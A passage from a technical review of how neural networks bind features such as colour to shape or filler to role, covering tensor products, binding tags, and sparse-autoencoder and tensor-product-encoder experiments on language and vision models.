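leaving out the verb. The table for "the waiter thanked the chef" differs from this one by $(f_{\text{chef}} - f_{\text{waiter}})(r_{\text{subj}} - r_{\text{obj}})^T$, which is never zero as long as the two fillers differ and the two roles differ. The same vector $f_{\text{chef}}$ goes into both sentences, so what the network knows about chefs can carry over.

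To get a filler back, one needs an unbinding vector $u_{\text{subj}}$ whose inner product with $r_{\text{subj}}$ is 1 and with every other role is 0. Such a vector exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the rest. Then

$$S\,u_{\text{subj}} = f_{\text{chef}}\,(r_{\text{subj}} \cdot u_{\text{subj}}) + f_{\text{waiter}}\,(r_{\text{obj}} \cdot u_{\text{subj}}) = f_{\text{chef}}.$$

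For instance, if $r_{\text{subj}} = (1, 0)$ and $r_{\text{obj}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $u_{\text{subj}} = (1, -0.75)$ recovers the chef exactly. A cheaper method uses the role vector itself in place of $u_{\text{subj}}$. Here that gives $f_{\text{chef}} + 0.6\,f_{\text{waiter}}$, so the waiter leaks into the answer. Smolensky calls this intrusion and shows that its size, relative to the correct filler, is

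$$\frac{r_j \cdot r_i}{\lVert r_i \rVert^2}$$

when one asks for role $i$ and role $j$ interferes. A network that unbinds in the cheap way would therefore confuse the fillers of similar roles more than those of dissimilar ones.

Whether a tensor product preserves the pairing depends on the choice of roles. Smolensky considers storing the letter pairs $ab$ and $cd$ together, with "first position" and "second position" as the roles. The sum contains $a$ and $c$ as first letters and $b$ and $d$ as second letters, so the pairs $ad$ and $cb$ would give the same sum. This is the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate with John and Bill. It also applies to the red square and blue circle if the roles are "colour" and "shape". The pairing survives if the role of each letter is the letter that follows it, so that the code contains $a$-before-$b$ and $c$-before-$d$. The equivalent for objects is to bind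 the colour directly to the shape, as in $v_{\text{red}}v_{\text{square}}^T$.

An outer product of two vectors with $n$ entries has $n^2$ entries, too many for the network's original $n$ dimensions. A network could compress it with a fixed linear map $\pi$ and accept some error when unbinding. If $x$ has feature strengths $a_i$ and $y$ has strengths $b_j$, the compressed code is

$$\pi(xy^T) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,\pi(v_iv_j^T).$$

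Every ordered pair of features now has a direction, up to $m^2$ in all, because any feature can serve as a role. Matrix binding is the special case with a few fixed roles, since for any fixed $y$ the map from $x$ to $\pi(xy^T)$ is multiplication by a matrix. Two roles give $2m$ directions.

Most of these directions would be hard to learn. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and each appears in either position in one activation out of 1,000. There are then a million possible pairs, and a given pair appears about once in a million activations. An SAE would need about 100 million training examples to include that pair a hundred times. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine that "inspiring" and "architecture" are each common enough to have a latent, while "inspiring architecture" is not. The SAE would then miss the rare combinations, which would be part of the network's "dark matter".

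The pairs that are frequent enough would show up as oddly specific latents. Wattenberg and Viégas point to a dictionary trained by Bricken and colleagues (2023), which had no latent for English prepositions in general but had one for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. An outer-product code would produce latents like these, but other codes can too, so they are weak evidence for it. If the code is a product, factoring these latents could recover the simpler features behind them.

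*PolySAE* (2026) adds products of latents to the decoder, so that a combination need not have a latent of its own. This helps with meanings that depend on several features at once, but it does not by itself recover pairings. If the latents for red, square, blue and circle have the same values for both members of a swap pair, all their products do too, and red × circle is as large as red × square.

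Some binding codes would hide even individual features. In one that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, every entry of a vector is 0 or 1, and the network shuffles the entries of $y$ and adds them to $x$ modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Knowing $y$ is enough to undo this and recover $x$. But if each entry of $y$ is 0 and 1 equally often, so is each entry of the result, whatever $x$ was. The average over many values of $y$ is therefore the same for "red" as for any other feature, and a linear search would find no direction for it. Wattenberg and Viégas think such codes seem far removed from language models, though they cite some evidence that networks compute sums of this kind. They describe the evidence that real networks use tensor products as mixed.

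### Tags and pointers

For a transformer that leaves "red" and "square" at separate tokens, Wattenberg and Viégas compare two ways of marking the pair with familiar tricks from programming. A pointer stores the address of the partner. If $p_j$ is the vector for position $j$, the token at position $i$ becomes

$$t_i + A_r p_j,$$

where the matrix $A_r$ stands for the relation. An identifier, or ID, is a tag that both partners carry. There is a matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ that extracts the tag, and two tokens belong together if

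$$A_{\text{id}}t_i \approx A_{\text{id}}t_j.$$

Pointers might produce recognisable latents, because the same positions recur across texts. A latent that means "bound to the item at position 7" would be puzzling at first, since its top examples would share no topic or grammar, but a patient researcher could work out what it means.

Tags are harder. Suppose the phrase "a red square and a blue circle" produces the vectors

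$$v_{\text{red}} + q_1, \quad v_{\text{square}} + q_1, \quad v_{\text{blue}} + q_2, \quad v_{\text{circle}} + q_2.$$

If the network uses the same few tags every time, an SAE could learn a latent for $q_1$ and another for $q_2$. "A red circle and a blue square" would then activate the same six latents somewhere in the phrase. Only the list of active latents for each token would show that "square" now comes with $q_2$. Pooling the latents over the whole phrase, as people often do to summarise a text, would lose the pairing.

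The tags might also be new for each text. The scheme requires only that $q_1$ be far enough from $q_2$, not that it have a stable meaning. No tag direction would then recur often enough for the SAE to learn a latent for it. The SAE would either leave the tags in its reconstruction error or use several latents to cover the space they lie in, and the top examples of those latents would have nothing in common. Wattenberg and Viégas conclude that dictionary learning and ordinary linear probes may find no useful signal here. The information lies in the match between two tokens, which an SAE that processes one token at a time cannot detect.

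Feng and Steinhardt found tags of this kind in language models, so this prediction is based on a code that real networks use. But they reported only that nearby tags are more likely to match. The more pessimistic version of the argument depends on the tags being effectively random from one text to the next, which is a guess.

One remedy would be to analyse pairs of tokens. Subtracting one token's vector from another's cancels any tag they share, as in $(v_{\text{red}} + q_1) - (v_{\text{square}} + q_1) = v_{\text{red}} - v_{\text{square}}$. The difference between "red" and "circle" still contains $q_1 - q_2$ because their tags differ. Wattenberg and Viégas propose training dictionaries on such differences, mainly because differences between tokens already seem to encode grammatical relations.

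### Three colours and two shapes

We would expect a latent for red squares whether a network binds features with outer products or only adds them, so finding one does not distinguish between the two.

In a simple example, a network represents three colours with directions $c_1, c_2, c_3$ and two shapes with directions $s_1, s_2$, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Each picture contains one object, which the network represents as the sum $h = c_i + s_j$. An SAE could reconstruct these activations perfectly with five latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. Each object would activate two latents, each at strength 1, giving a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

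It could do equally well with six latents, one for each combination, pointing in the directions

$$d_{ij} = \frac{c_i + s_j}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps their length at 1. Each object now activates a single latent at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction loss, so the total loss favours the six conjunctions. A penalty on the number of active latents would also favour them, because they use one latent per object instead of two. The network is the same in both cases, so the preference comes entirely from the SAE's training objective.

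The size of the dictionary limits this effect. Six conjunction latents are only one more than five single-feature latents, but 30 colours and 20 shapes would need 600 conjunction latents, compared with 50 single-feature latents. An SAE with room for 200 latents might learn conjunctions for the most common combinations and single features for the rest.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested the idea that sparsity favours combinations, using a network with only two hidden dimensions. After a reader worked through the mathematics, the post's author agreed in the comments that the first dataset did not contain the intended features, so the SAE had not really learned composed ones. The same doubt applies to the coloured shapes. If no colour ever appears without a shape, one could say that red squares are the true features of the dataset and that "red" is the abstraction.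 We cannot tell from the activations alone which description is right. The argument that the conjunctions are an artefact depends on knowing that the network built its vectors by adding a colour and a shape.

### What a swap pair adds

The difference between adding and binding appears once there are two objects. A plain sum gives both pictures in a swap pair the same vector $h$. It follows that no SAE, no probe of any size and no later layer that reads only this vector can distinguish them. Conversely, if a model reliably answers questions about both pictures correctly, then the activations it uses are not just a sum of features, or they are not confined to this one vector.

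It is instructive to see what the six conjunction latents do here. An encoder that works perfectly on single objects is

$$z_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; 2\,\langle d_{ij}, h \rangle - \sqrt{2}\right).$$

For a lone red square, the inner product is $\sqrt{2}$ for the "red square" latent and at most half that for the others, and only the right latent is active. For the two-object picture, the inner product is $\sqrt{2}$ for red square, blue circle, red circle and blue square alike, so all four latents are fully active, including two for objects that are not in the picture. The dictionary itself produces these illusory conjunctions, even though every latent seemed accurate on single objects. Training on two-object pictures would change the activation strengths, but each latent would still be equally active for both members of the swap pair.

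With an outer-product code, the same six labels would behave differently. Let $e_{ij} = \pi(c_is_j^T)$ be the direction for each combination, and suppose these directions are nearly perpendicular. The first picture gives $e_{\text{red,square}} + e_{\text{blue,circle}}$ and the second gives $e_{\text{red,circle}} + e_{\text{blue,square}}$. A suitable dictionary has two active latents for each picture, with none in common. A single swap pair like this one distinguishes this dictionary from the other one, but labels and top examples on single objects do not, so a "red square" latent by itself does not show that the network binds.

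Real activations are seldom exact sums, and the pairing may make up only a small part of them. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) measured this in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* using CLIP, a model that turns a whole image or caption into a single vector. For captions describing two objects, adding one vector per object accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the model's output, and adding one vector per feature accounted for 83 per cent. The gap was larger for images. A dictionary of single features could therefore rebuild most of the caption vector and still miss which features belong together. Because a low reconstruction error does not show that the dictionary captures binding, one has to check whether the latents change when the pairing does.

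Position needs some care too. In "a red square and a blue circle", exchanging the shapes also moves the word "square" to the end. A network that records the place of each word will have different activations for the two phrases, even if it never forms anything like "red square". One can control for this by running each phrase in both orders and averaging. With slots, the average for the first pairing is

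$$\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)(v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}),$$

and the average for the second pairing is identical. With a direction for each combination that does not depend on position, the averages still differ. So a difference between single phrases shows that the pairing is recoverable somehow, perhaps only from word order, whereas a difference that survives the averaging cannot come from a sum of features in slots.

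## Experiments that train sparse dictionaries on composite content

Idealised codes allow exact predictions about what a dictionary will contain, but a trained SAE also depends on its data, size and random initialisation. Most experiments use simple composites, such as a coloured shape or a name like "Einstein", and very few use two objects whose features could be swapped.

### Toy data

Toy experiments let researchers choose the true features in advance, although this is harder than it sounds. The reader who found the flaw in the first dataset of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* also objected to the second, in which the points were spread evenly over a square. The principal directions of a square are its diagonals, so an SAE's diagonal latents may reflect the shape of the data rather than a combination of two features.

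A cleaner example uses points on a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents all learned to divide the circle into arcs, with each latent responding to its own arc. More latents slightly reduced the total loss. A little geometry explains why the gain is small. A point halfway between two neighbouring latents needs both of them, and if their directions are an angle $\theta$ apart, their summed strength is

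$$\frac{1}{\cos(\theta/2)}.$$

The penalty is 1.41 for 4 latents, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24, compared with 1 for a point that lies exactly on a latent. Adding more latents keeps lowering the penalty, but by less and less.

The colour circle has only two dimensions, but an SAE can divide it among as many latents as are available, which may leave too few for rarer features. A long list of latents such as "orange-red", "red" and "crimson" therefore doesn't show that the network has many separate colour features, and the network may still represent a rare combination that has no latent.

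### Splitting latents with a second dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for combinations in dictionaries trained on a real language model, GPT-2 Small. They compared eight SAEs for the same layer, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it gets worse, the latent duplicates information already there.

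In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary. The others had counterparts, and some resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To take such latents apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. If $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, the meta-SAE approximates it by

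$$w_i \approx \sum_k a_{ik}\,m_k,$$

where the $m_k$ are the directions of the meta-latents and only a few of the strengths $a_{ik}$ are above zero. They used a dictionary of 49,152 latents and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and, less helpfully, Californian cities.

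Leask and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the active meta-latents and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore mixtures of latents from a small one.

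A meta-SAE could help with binding because it would treat two kinds of "red square" latent differently. If the network adds a colour direction to a shape direction, the latents for red squares and red circles have an inner product of 1/2 and share a "red" component, which a meta-SAE can find. If the network uses outer products instead, the two directions are nearly perpendicular and have no common component. The Einstein latent looks like the additive kind. Such a latent can usefully label a familiar person, but it doesn't show that the network could track which of two unfamiliar people was the German and which was the scientist.

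The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions. Some of the unexplained variance might come from codes that are not sums, but a meta-SAE with 2,304 entries would leave some variance unexplained in any case. The study covered two language models and none of the largest dictionaries.

### Absorption

A dictionary can also show feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate whenever a more specific one applies. Suppose an SAE has latents for "red" and "red square". Both apply to a red square, but the sparsity penalty is lower if only the "red square" latent activates and it encodes the red as well.

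*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves this for a general feature $f_1$ and a specific feature $f_2$ that never occurs without it. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. When both features are present, the activation is $f_1 + f_2$. The general latent supplies $(1-\delta)f_1$ and the specific latent supplies $f_2 + \delta f_1$, so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular and all directions in the dictionary have length 1, the summed strength of the two latents is

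$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

This falls steadily from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with complete absorption. The reconstruction loss cannot prevent it, because that loss is zero throughout.

Absorption makes labels unreliable, and this does not show in a latent's top examples. The inputs that most strongly activate the "red" latent are red, and the red squares it misses never appear among them. Someone using the latent to check whether a scene contains red would get false negatives for exactly those combinations common enough to have their own latent.

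### Conditions for recovering the true features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out when an SAE can be expected to find the true features at all. They start from a list of feature strengths $x$ and a matrix $W$ that compresses it into an activation with fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$. Some features must then share dimensions. Cui and colleagues study an SAE without biases or a sparsity penalty, and assume that features which share dimensions lie in opposite pairs or regular polygons. They show that one of the best possible SAEs uses $W^T$ as its encoder, so it returns

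$$\hat{x} = \sigma(W^TWx),$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero. This is often not $x$. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions along the same dimension. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature has become weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. If "red" and "blue" shared a dimension in this way, a picture that contained both at equal strength would have a zero there, and the SAE would find neither.

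The positive theorem shows that recovery becomes exact as features become extremely sparse, because almost every activation that contains any feature then contains only one, and nothing interferes with it. But a swap pair needs four features at once, or two if the network has a feature for each combination, so the theorem guarantees success only where there is nothing to bind. It also assumes that features occur independently, but colours and shapes don't if every object has one of each.

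Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to dimensions that many features share, and report that this made latents easier to interpret. They still aim to recover the list $x$, so if its entries are single features, even a perfect recovery does not show which features are paired.

### Dictionaries that disagree

The features a dictionary learns depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each latent with one in the other dictionary to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

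By this measure, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in the other eight.

Unshared latents were less interpretable on average, but many had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. SAEs trained with the summed-strength penalty agreed more than those that keep only the $k$ largest entries, and larger dictionaries agreed less than smaller ones. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries trained with the same penalty had found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared.

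If a dictionary has no "red square" latent, another training run on the same activations might well produce one, so a claim that a network does or doesn't have latents for combinations needs to hold across several runs.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to isolate a stable core of latents. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which pushes its latents towards general features. They trained such SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B in seven rounds. After each round they kept the latents in the smallest dictionary that together accounted for 90 per cent of that dictionary's estimated effect on the model's next-word predictions. Of about 65,000 latents, 197 were kept in both of the last two rounds. This is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because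 each round began with the frozen encoder directions of the previously selected latents. The result shows that these latents remained useful, but not that independent runs would rediscover them.

### Do larger dictionaries find basic units?

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues that enlarging a dictionary may take it further from a network's basic features. Grindrod disputes the view that a language model's representation of a word's meaning is built from the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. A small dictionary has to reuse its entries across many words. Researchers have since moved from dictionaries of 4,096 entries to some with 34 million, far more than there are words in the vocabulary. An SAE of that size doesn't have to find fundamental features, and the sparsity penalty favours entries for specific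 combinations.

Grindrod also argues that a set of latents adding up to the vector for "king" does not by itself show that the latents are parts of the meaning of "king". By analogy, if someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and one could rebuild many words from a common stock of them, but a column would not be part of any word's meaning. A random sample of 25 latents from Gemma dictionaries supports this doubt, since it includes latents for air conditioning systems, sports injuries and a keyword in computer code.

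One reply is that better training could fix this. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption and composed latents, and Grindrod accepts that their most general latents look more general. But a sample of these still included ones about database operations and error handling in code, which are unlikely building blocks for ordinary words. Another possible reply is that meta-SAEs can split the specific latents after training. The results are encouraging for Einstein but less so for Android.

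The dispute matters for binding because describing new combinations requires reusable units. Even perfectly basic units, however, would not record how the features are paired.

### Products of latents

*PolySAE* tries to keep latents simple by letting the decoder combine them. It starts with a standard linear encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a sparse list $z$. The decoder then adds three kinds of term:

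$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_iz_j\,b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_iz_jz_k\,g_{ijk}.$$

In the first sum, each latent contributes its own direction $a_i$, as in a standard SAE. The second sum adds a direction $b_{ij}$ for each pair of active latents, and the third adds one for each triple. The weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned, and if both are zero, the result is a standard SAE.

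With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE gets around this by first compressing $z$ into a short list of weighted sums, typically 64 of them. It squares each sum and maps the squares back to the space of activations. Squaring produces the products, since

$$(u_1z_1 + u_2z_2)^2 = u_1^2z_1^2 + u_2^2z_2^2 + 2u_1u_2\,z_1z_2.$$

All the pairs thus share a small set of directions. For GPT-2 Small this makes the SAE only about 3 per cent larger.

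The paper's main example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE could give the company its own latent, or it could activate the latents for "star" and "coffee", but their sum might also describe a text about coffee and stars. PolySAE's decoder adds another direction for the product of those two latents, so it can represent the company without a separate latent.

The experiments compared PolySAE with standard SAEs on four language models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. Classifiers identified properties such as the topic of a news article or the language of a text from the single latent that best separated the classes. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were about 8 percentage points higher on average with PolySAE. The gain was about 12 points for GPT-2 Small but only about 3 for Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the four models. With five latents, the average gain fell to between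 5 and 6 points. These results suggest that PolySAE's individual latents correspond better to the labels, but none of the tasks tests whether the latents represent which feature belongs to which object.

The decoder's weights for pairs of latents were also nearly uncorrelated with how often the two latents were active together (0.06 over a million texts). If the weights merely reflected co-occurrence, the products would add little. In a standard SAE, the covariance of the latents had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because covariance itself measures how latents vary together, whereas the weights are parameters of the decoder. The low correlation shows that the weights don't follow co-occurrence, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

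The meanings of the pairs provide more direct evidence. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 1 how well each interaction matched the concept that its two latents would suggest, and 8,550 of 70,000 pairs scored above 0.9. PolySAE's directions were also better at steering GPT-2. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" led the model to complete a sentence about a disputed pipeline with "Keystone XL". But the steering vector was $a_i + a_j$, the sum of the two latents' own directions. The test therefore shows that training with products improves those directions, but it does not test the product terms themselves.

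These products capture what a combination of features means. They cannot capture which features belong together if the latents only record that a feature is present, because all four products of a colour with a shape are then active for both members of a swap pair. One can work out the cost. Suppose the two pictures have different activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ but the encoder assigns both the same $z$. Any decoder then has to give both the same reconstruction. The best it can do is to return their average, which leaves a mean squared error of

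$$\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert^2.$$

No number of higher-order terms in the decoder can reduce this, because the encoder has already lost the difference.

PolySAE's products also can't show which role the chef and the waiter each play in a sentence, because PolySAE multiplies latents from a single list, and chef × waiter equals waiter × chef. A tensor product instead joins each filler to a separate role. PolySAE's products would be more useful if the latents already specified slots. For example, the product of latents for "red in the first slot" and "square in the first slot" would represent a red square, and it would change if the two objects swapped colors. It is unknown whether any trained PolySAE contains such latents.

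### A relation between two objects

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tests SAEs on pairs of images that contain the same objects in different arrangements. The study examines why vision-language models, which answer questions about images, raise false alarms about workers near excavators. Zhou made 355 pairs by pasting the same worker into the same scene, once close to the excavator and once far from it.

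Zhou trained SAEs on activations from five places in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using about 45,000 construction and everyday images. Zhou scored each latent by the probability that it responds more strongly to a randomly chosen positive image than to a negative one, so chance is 0.5. On images not used to select the latents, the best latent for the presence of a worker scored 0.857, and the best for an excavator scored 0.826. The best latent for near versus far scored 0.548, while a linear probe trained on activations from the same layer scored 0.824.

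The information was therefore available in the activations, but no single latent represented it well. Zhou concludes that the model spreads the relation over many units. That is plausible, but the SAE may instead have split a simpler code across several latents, or lost that code in the 16 to 20 per cent of variance it failed to reconstruct. A probe trained on all the latents together could help distinguish these possibilities. The linear probe fell to 0.521 on unedited photographs, so it may have learned something peculiar to the pasted scenes.

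Distance is also simpler than assignment, because there is only one worker and one excavator. A more direct test would compare a trained SAE's latents on the two members of a swap pair, but no such test seems to have been published. None of these SAE studies looked for latents that correspond to binding IDs, although the algebra suggests an SAE might miss them.

### Slots trained with labels

If an unsupervised dictionary doesn't contain the relation researchers want, they can train one that does. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserved some latents for relations such as "birth city" and "university". They first trained an SAE on GPT-2 in the usual way, with 10,000 free latents. Then they added three terms to the loss: one that assigns each relation to its own latent, one that keeps information about the relations out of the free latents, and one that makes the reserved latents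 useful for predicting the answer.

Yang and colleagues' first task used questions about 1,000 invented people and six relations. In the sixth layer, the right slot was the most active for every test question, and for 91 per cent of questions with unfamiliar wording. They also tested whether the slots could change the model's answers. When they asked for a person's birth date but added the direction of the "university" slot, the model named that person's university. Such swaps succeeded 85 per cent of the time at a moderate strength (the abstract gives 94.8 per cent), but only 23 per cent at five times that strength. Without the term that separates the slots from the free latents, success fell to 5 per cent.

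These slots represent which relation a question is about, but not the whole binding, because the "university" slot is the same for everybody and the model has to find the right person's university by other means. In the terms used for sentences, the slot is a role without a filler. For example, in 75 per cent of the failed swaps, the model gave an answer of the right type, such as a university, but the wrong one for that person.

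Supervised latents for images have a similar limit. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) changes "brune" to "blond" in the representation of a prompt about a girl on horseback. The prompt describes only one girl, so the experiment doesn't test whether the edit can change one person's hair without changing another's.

Yang and colleagues' second task comes closer to binding. It has 20 relations and questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model first writes the mentor's name, then the name of the mentor's classmate. They trained the "mentor" slot to be active at the first name and the "classmate" slot at the second, and the right slot was the most active at every step. "Who is the mentor of the classmate of Barbara?" would involve the same two slots in the opposite order, so only the positions at which the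 slots are active distinguish the two questions. However, the training labels prescribed this arrangement, and Yang and colleagues note that the match between relations and slots need not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the relations.

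## Experiments that fit role-filler formulas to network activations

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for parts in a network's activations. They can also start by guessing which structure the network represents, then write a formula that turns that structure into a vector and check how closely the vector matches the real activation. For "the chef will see the pilot", they might guess that the network pairs "chef" with the role of subject, "see" with verb and "pilot" with object.

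The formula is a tensor product followed by a linear map:

$$\hat{h} = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^T\Big) + b.$$

Here $f_i$ and $r_i$ are vectors for the fillers and roles, and $\mathrm{vec}$ writes the table of numbers as one list. $W$ and $b$ convert this list into a vector of the same size as the activation $h$. The researchers freeze the network and train $f_i$, $r_i$, $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared distance between $\hat{h}$ and $h$. The fitted formula, called a tensor product encoder, computes $\hat{h}$ from the filler-role pairs alone.

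Researchers score the fit in two ways. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the activations that the formula explains. Substitution accuracy is the share of outputs that are entirely correct when researchers replace the activation $h$ with the formula's approximation $\hat{h}$ and run the rest of the network.

### Digit sequences in recurrent networks

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector as they go. An encoder read up to six digits, and a decoder had to reproduce them from the encoder's final vector, so that vector had to contain their order.

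When the roles were positions counted from the left, substitution accuracy was 87 per cent. Counting from the right gave 11 per cent, and counting from both ends gave over 99 per cent. When every digit had the same role, which turns the formula into an unordered list, accuracy was zero.

The task determined which roles worked. For networks that reversed the digits, roles that counted from the right scored 99 per cent, while roles that counted from the left scored 6 per cent. For networks that sorted the digits, the original order was irrelevant, and an unordered list did almost as well (89 per cent) as the best set of roles (92 per cent). None of the roles fitted one design, which read and wrote in both directions at once, but that design solved its task only 83 per cent of the time.

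McCoy and colleagues also tested four sentence encoders. They trained classifiers on the original sentence vectors and checked whether the predictions stayed the same when vectors computed from the formula replaced the originals. On three of four tasks, an unordered list of words did about as well as any set of roles. On the fourth, judging whether one sentence implies another, roles helped some encoders. McCoy and colleagues suggested that most training tasks did little to make these encoders represent structure.

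### Subjects and objects in language models

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) extended the method to current language models. They first trained three kinds of recurrent network to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. Substitution accuracy averaged 99.97 per cent and $R^2$ averaged 0.94. For the simplest network on the reversal task, $R^2$ was only 0.83, but every output was correct, so the unexplained variance did not affect the answers.

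Zhang and McCoy's sentences all had the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with subjects and objects drawn from 77 occupations and verbs from a set of five. $R^2$ was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. For language models, they used the final-layer vector at the full stop, which can contain information about the whole sentence. $R^2$ was 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that these values are lower because the language models were not trained to summarise a sentence in that vector.

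As with CLIP's caption vectors, a high $R^2$ does not by itself show that the formula captures the pairing. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from the vectors at the full stop in seven language models, then gave it the formula's vectors instead. When the formula had roles for subject, verb and object, the decoder reconstructed simple sentences perfectly. This would have been impossible with only one role, because the formula would then give both members of a swap pair the same vector. The fitted formula therefore captures the pairing, but this result doesn't show that the language models use it, because the decoder was trained separately.

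### Building probes and dictionaries from the fit

If the formula is right, one can calculate a probe from it without training one. To find the subject of a sentence, one first undoes the linear map to recover an estimate $\hat{E}$ of the table $\sum_i f_i r_i^T$. Multiplying $\hat{E}$ by the unbinding vector for the subject role, $u_{\text{subj}}$, estimates the subject's filler vector. The score for each candidate word $f$ is then

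$$f^T\hat{E}\,u_{\text{subj}}.$$

Every step is linear in the activation, so the result is an ordinary linear probe. On Qwen3-8B, this probe identified the subject 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for a trained probe. The gap was larger for the embedding model ModernBERT (89.6 against 99.3 per cent).

The constructed probes for subjects and objects use the same filler vectors and differ only in the unbinding vector. Replacing $u_{\text{subj}}$ with $u_{\text{obj}}$ while keeping the vector for "chef" may therefore fix a probe that detects "chef" as a subject but misses it as an object.

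Undoing the linear map $W$ is not straightforward. In the digit experiments, it compresses a table of 4,096 numbers into as few as 256, so many different tables produce the same activation. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse and tune it on a batch of activations whose correct pairs they know. They say they have no principled explanation for why it works.

An SAE follows from the same calculation, with one latent for each pair of a word and a role. The template needs 77 latents for subjects, 5 for verbs and 77 for objects, or 159 in total. Choosing one from each group specifies a sentence, so these 159 latents can cover

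$$77 \times 5 \times 77 = 29{,}645$$

sentences. A dictionary of words without roles would need only 82 latents, but it could not separate any of the 14,630 swap pairs in this set. Separating them takes only a second copy of each noun, which is what Wattenberg and Viégas call an echo feature.

Zhang and McCoy compared these constructed SAEs with two kinds of trained SAE. The top-k SAEs had between 1,024 and 4,096 latents and used no labels. The supervised SAEs had 159 latents and were trained with labels for the pairs. "Quality" in the table is how often a latent responds more strongly to a sentence with its pair than to one without it, the same measure Zhou used (chance is 50 per cent). Each top-k latent counts towards the pair it matched best in the training data.

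| Model | Top-k: $R^2$ | Top-k: quality (%) | Supervised: $R^2$ | Supervised: quality (%) | Constructed: $R^2$ | Constructed: quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 | 72.5 | 0.968 | 100.0 | 0.929 | 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989 | 92.6 | 0.987 | 97.3 | 0.968 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979 | 80.8 | 0.965 | 99.4 | 0.916 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 94.1 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 0.993 | 94.9 |
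| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984 | 94.0 | 0.989 | 99.9 | 0.982 | 99.3 |
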